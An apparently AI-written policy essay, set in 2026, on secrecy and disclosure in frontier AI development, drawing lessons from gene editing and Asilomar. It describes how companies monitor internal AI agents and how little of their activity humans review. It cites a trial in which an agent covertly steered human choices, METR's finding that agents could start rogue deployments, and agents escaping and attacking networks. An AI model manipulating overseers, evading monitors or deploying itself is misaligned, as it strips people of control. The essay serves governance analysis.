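The secret lasted 17 months from the first meeting with prospective parents. It came out when a journalist found a description of the project that the biophysicist had posted in a clinical trial registry. The project closed as soon as the public knew, so Chen and colleagues think an earlier disclosure could have prevented some or all of the three births. They also think the people who kept quiet share the blame.

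*International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving scientists somewhere to report such work. This would have helped those who didn't know whom to tell more than those who feared for their careers. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that scientists might discuss their ideas less honestly if they expected others to publish their messages.

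The secrecy continued despite public attention. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reported that American universities had given incomplete or evasive accounts of their researchers' involvement, and that Chinese censors were removing news stories in which reporters asked what had happened to the twins.

### What Asilomar left out

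The best-known attempt by biologists to agree openly on limits to their research began in 1971, when a colleague phoned Paul Berg of Stanford to ask why he planned to put DNA from a virus that might cause cancer into common gut bacteria. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but talked to other scientists and dropped the experiment within months. In July 1974 he and others published a letter calling for a voluntary ban on two types of experiment that combined DNA from different organisms, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California, where they refined the ban and partly lifted it.

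Scientists followed a similar path with gene editing, according to *Trust in Science*, moving from informal talks to a published call for a ban and then a large conference. He Jiankui took part in some of these discussions. In early 2017 he wrote that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems, but within weeks he applied for approval to do it. The public agreement didn't stop him from breaking it in private.

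Asilomar's organisers also left out biological weapons, the most secret part of the problem. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, recounts that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out any discussion of them, even though he thought the new methods might be the most powerful yet for making them. One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against genetically altered military germs. The final statement said only that nobody should do certain experiments with the safeguards then available. The Soviet Union had already launched Ferment, its programme to engineer germs for use against people.

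Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons and later led the Sverdlovsk investigation, wasn't there. No one from Science for the People, a group that opposed genetic engineering, was there either. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the American debate after Asilomar moved from whether people should redesign human nature to accidental releases and who should regulate the research.

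The historian Benjamin Hurlbut told Cohen that relying on small groups led by scientists, as at Asilomar, had contributed to the gene-editing scandal. Hurlbut thought a 2017 report by one such group had failed to draw a clear enough line. Richard Hynes, who helped write the report, replied that the biophysicist had ignored its strict conditions. Hynes still wanted scientists to regulate themselves, alongside government regulation.

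### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg used the publication of a dangerous virus's details to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. Their example applies best to algorithmic secrets, because a training method can also fit into a paper and nobody can take it back once others have read it. It applies less well to model weights, because a thief can use them immediately, while someone who reads a virology paper still has to repeat difficult laboratory work.

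The H5N1 board's practical problem also applies to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI could take their encryption discoveries to the American government, which had an agency with the skill to assess them and a reason to warn others. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in a common training method would have to get the details to rivals in several countries, and there might be no agency ready to pass them on.

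Chen and colleagues wanted scientists in every field to reconsider their habit of silence. Employees of AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet. Some have spoken anyway, as Mills's anonymous sources did, but the public still couldn't examine the models they described.

Biopreparat shows the danger of agreements that nobody can check, but it may make an AI agreement look harder to verify than it is. At least until training gets much cheaper, a project that trains frontier models is harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine plant. *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control* lists AI among the technologies that could worsen suspicions about biological weapons.

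Meselson's team could reconstruct the Sverdlovsk release without the military's help because it could use the victims' graves and the airport's weather records as evidence. But when an AI system misbehaves entirely inside its developer's computers, the main evidence is the developer's own logs, which the developer could delete or withhold. A regulator could require the developer to store copies with an outside organisation, so that investigators wouldn't have to depend on the developer for them.

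Asilomar is the hardest case to repeat. Berg and his colleagues could name the experiments they wanted to stop, and the halt lasted about seven months. AI developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and in seven months the lead among released models may change several times. Developers could still agree on limits in public, as the biologists did, but a secret military project would probably not take part.

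## What can be disclosed without helping rivals or thieves

AI developers can tell people what a system can do and how risky it is while keeping the weights, code and training recipe secret. The American biosecurity board wanted the bird flu papers handled in a similar way.

Some disclosures that inform the public also help rivals. If a company publishes how much computing power a model needed, the public gets a better idea of the risk, but rivals also learn something about how the model was built. Anyone who can question a model at length can also distil it, which means using its answers to train another model.

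### Scores, access and safety cases

In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wanted chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Voluntary commitments and government rules would then make the promise hard to break quietly:

- Once its models reached agreed benchmark scores, a company would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest.
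- It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally, so that they could look for faults and do alignment research.
- It would publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believed it wasn't endangering the public, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise the document online without asking permission.

Kokotajlo accepted that disclosure would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but he expected company leaders and officials to exaggerate the harm. He thought China would already know most of it, and that the arguments in a safety case wouldn't help anyone develop AI faster.

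He is probably right about the safety case, as long as it doesn't describe safeguards in detail. Giving researchers access is riskier. Suppose 1% of the ten thousand researchers secretly worked for a rival, and each collected a million tokens of answers a day. The rival would have a billion tokens in ten days, and American agencies have described distillation campaigns that used billions. If the company limited each researcher to 10,000 tokens a day, the same group would need almost three years to collect that many. But that limit would also hinder honest researchers, who may need thousands of answers to find a rare fault.

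Access would make the published scores easier to verify, because researchers could rerun the tests. They would still have to trust that the company had given them its best model.

### What a company could report about internal models

Charnock and colleagues worked out in more detail what a company could report about the models it uses internally, and sorted the information into four categories. The table gives one disclosure from each category, with a danger and a remedy they discuss.

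| Category | Disclosure | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How much of the computing power for running models goes to internal ones | Rivals may see a shift towards internal research and speed up their own | Publish a broad summary and give exact figures only to regulators or evaluators |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do | Rivals may learn where in the training process the company uses AI | Name broad tasks, such as coding, and describe the details privately |
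| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards the company uses | An attacker or a misaligned model may find a weakness | Publish a general account and send the details through secure channels |
| Governance | How the company reviews its own rules for internal use | The company may avoid looking for problems that it would have to publish | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

A confidential review may make a company more honest with the reviewer, but the public won't know if the reviewer found something alarming and the company ignored it.

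Charnock and colleagues suggested that companies write a new report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Reporting significant changes matters because a different company often takes the lead at the frontier in less than 90 days. They preferred regular reports to a section in the document that accompanies each new product, since much internal work isn't tied to a particular release. Regular reports would become essential if companies stopped releasing their best models, an option that employees described to Mills.

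For companies that wouldn't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues picked four to start with:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- How many of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

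The answers wouldn't tell a rival how to train a better model, although news of a large jump in ability would show it what to aim for.

Outsiders would find these reports hard to check. Charnock and colleagues thought companies had only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That deterrent works only if someone eventually learns the truth, and California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public.

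### How much AI research the agents do

Apollo Research has proposed a reporting standard for "Handoff", the part of companies' internal AI use that worries it most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) defines Handoff as the ongoing delegation of all AI research and development inside a company to AI agents, including high-level decisions such as whether a model is safe to deploy. Handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect to reach that point between 2027 and 2028.

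Most of their main figures come from the companies themselves.

| Figure | Origin |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase (November 2026) | Reported by Anthropic |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (August 2026) | Reported by Anthropic |
| About 30,000 agents do research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time (August 2026) | Reported by Anthropic |
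| OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday (November 2026) | Reported by OpenAI |
| Dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of agent activity | Inferred by Apollo from both companies' figures |

Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the research the company measured.

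Apollo derived its figure from numbers that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed. Anthropic said that each week its automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, or one to two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people reviewed about 50, or at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that a person reviewed between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions. These numbers cover only safety reviews. Engineers also look at the work of agents they are using, so people may still see some of the other 99.99%.

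The companies choose what to measure, and their measures don't match. Nobody can tell from Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 5.7 workdays which company has handed over more. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body, to set up a task force and write a common standard quickly. They suggest that companies report:

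- the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss;
- the time between an agent's harmful action and a person fixing the problem;
- how autonomous the agents are in each kind of research task, on a scale from 0 to 5;
- how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without approval;
- which decisions only people may make, how often people reject planted bad proposals, and any case in which an agent made such a decision anyway.

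The second measure would have been informative in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September. OpenAI's system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours.

The planted proposals test whether human approval is a real check. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. Some might have chosen it anyway, but a company that reported only that "a human approves every large training run" would leave out how easily the agent could steer that human.

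Most of this would be of little use to a competitor, because it describes how a company supervises its agents, not how it trained them. The autonomy scores are an exception, since they could show a rival which research jobs are worth automating. Pistillo and colleagues would allow companies to report confidentially to the government, which would reduce that problem. They also want independent examiners to check the reports. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but a company grading its own planted-flaw tests would also have an interest in the results.

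### What the law requires

No law in force in December 2026 requires anything as specific as Apollo's standard. The main texts, which Charnock and colleagues quote, address internal use in more general terms.

| Text | Duty concerning internal use | Who sees the result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Describe "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" | The public sees the company's framework; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets quarterly summaries | In force |
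| New York's RAISE Act | Address "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" in a framework | State officials get confidential quarterly summaries | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used" | The EU's AI Office | Applies to companies that sign it |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both state laws specifically mention the risk that a model will get around its developer's oversight.

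SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity.

A developer can comply fully with SB 53 and still tell the public very little. It must publish how it assesses the risk from internal use, but the assessments themselves go to state officials in summary form. Rivals learn almost nothing from this, and neither do most outside scientists. In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated.

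SB 53 also bars companies from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This whistleblower clause doesn't mention journalists, so it probably wouldn't protect someone who spoke to a reporter. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Companies that sign the European code promise not to retaliate against staff who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. Kokotajlo's proposal to let employees criticise a safety case in public goes further than either text.

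Reporting to an official is also a fairly safe way to disclose a secret. An employee can describe a dangerous experiment in full without a rival hearing about it, but the report is useful only if the official has the expertise to understand the warning and the power to act on it.

In November, Pistillo and colleagues still described federal reporting duties as proposals. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require safety frameworks and give the secretary of commerce emergency powers. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the secretary of homeland security. The leading American companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but the accord is voluntary.

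### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can examine a company's secrets and publish conclusions that don't reveal them. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, and METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments. The public learned of a serious risk without any company having to tell its rivals how it had trained its models.

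In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic's hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

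Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that internal AI systems were probably helping Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive independent assessment so far, but they note that redactions removed most of the decisive evidence and that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.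 Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of the result, though this is better than relying on Anthropic's.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the arrangement fulfils the White House Accord, as OpenAI says, but notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The terms for Apollo support his reading, because OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may interview, whereas METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

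Anthropic has therefore largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI has made a start. Both arrangements could leak secrets, since METR's staff can't forget what they have seen at one company when they visit the other. Using separate teams would reduce that risk but make it harder for METR to notice that both companies had made the same mistake.

### A common measure and a common limit

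Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures in November to propose a limit that rivals could share. Developers would promise not to train models past a certain score until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit and the milestone for crossing it.

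The figures are easier to interpret as perplexity, which is e raised to the log-perplexity if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
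| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Microsoft published its score after OpenAI let it use the same test text. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said the score put MAI-2 Base in the same range as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The scores are comparable because the two companies also use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

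Most developers use different tokenizers. Suppose two models both score 0.8 per token, where lower is better, but the first model's tokens average four characters and the second's average three. The first model then scores 0.20 per character and the second 0.27, so the first is the better predictor. Suleyman suggested reporting a score per byte of text, which would remove the effect of token length.

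The companies would also need a shared test. OpenAI's test text is a snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times reported, so OpenAI can hardly give copies to every rival. A developer with a copy could also train on the text and get an artificially good score. A safer option would be for an independent evaluator to keep a secret text and test each company's models on it, although a company could still hide its best model. Open-weight models would be the easiest to check, because anyone can download them.

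A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki listed this among the metric's weaknesses and noted that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements but didn't say which.

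He also left out most of what an agreement would need. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he gave no first limit or date. OpenAI had said in a September post on AI policy that it would work on standards with other developers "with or without government support" and push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop, but it didn't say there what would trigger a halt.

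Publishing the scores could speed up a competitor even though they don't reveal how the models were built. Microsoft now knows roughly how far its model is behind OpenAI's, and every developer knows the score at which OpenAI's models began to produce new mathematics. A shared limit could keep close rivals from racing harder in response, but OpenAI published the scores before anyone had agreed to one.

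Anthropic hasn't published its scores. Mowshowitz urged it to do so, but acknowledged that securities law may prevent this. The company recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December. If it published an important figure during that period that wasn't in its filing to investors, it might also face legal claims. According to Mowshowitz, that filing says that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

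### Warnings between governments

A limit that only American companies accepted would do little to reassure people who worry about China. So far, the two governments have agreed to less than a shared limit. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026.

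A useful warning needs very little technical detail. A government could report when AI agents escaped, which networks they attacked and whether anyone stopped them, without mentioning how a company trained them. A government receiving the report could then check it against records from its own networks. It would have no such records for an incident that stayed inside a foreign laboratory, so without a report it couldn't tell whether one had happened.

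Warning people about an attack that AI agents could carry out would reveal that somebody had built agents capable of it. That does little harm if the developer is a well-known company. If the agents came from a secret state project, the government would have to reveal the project to warn anyone.
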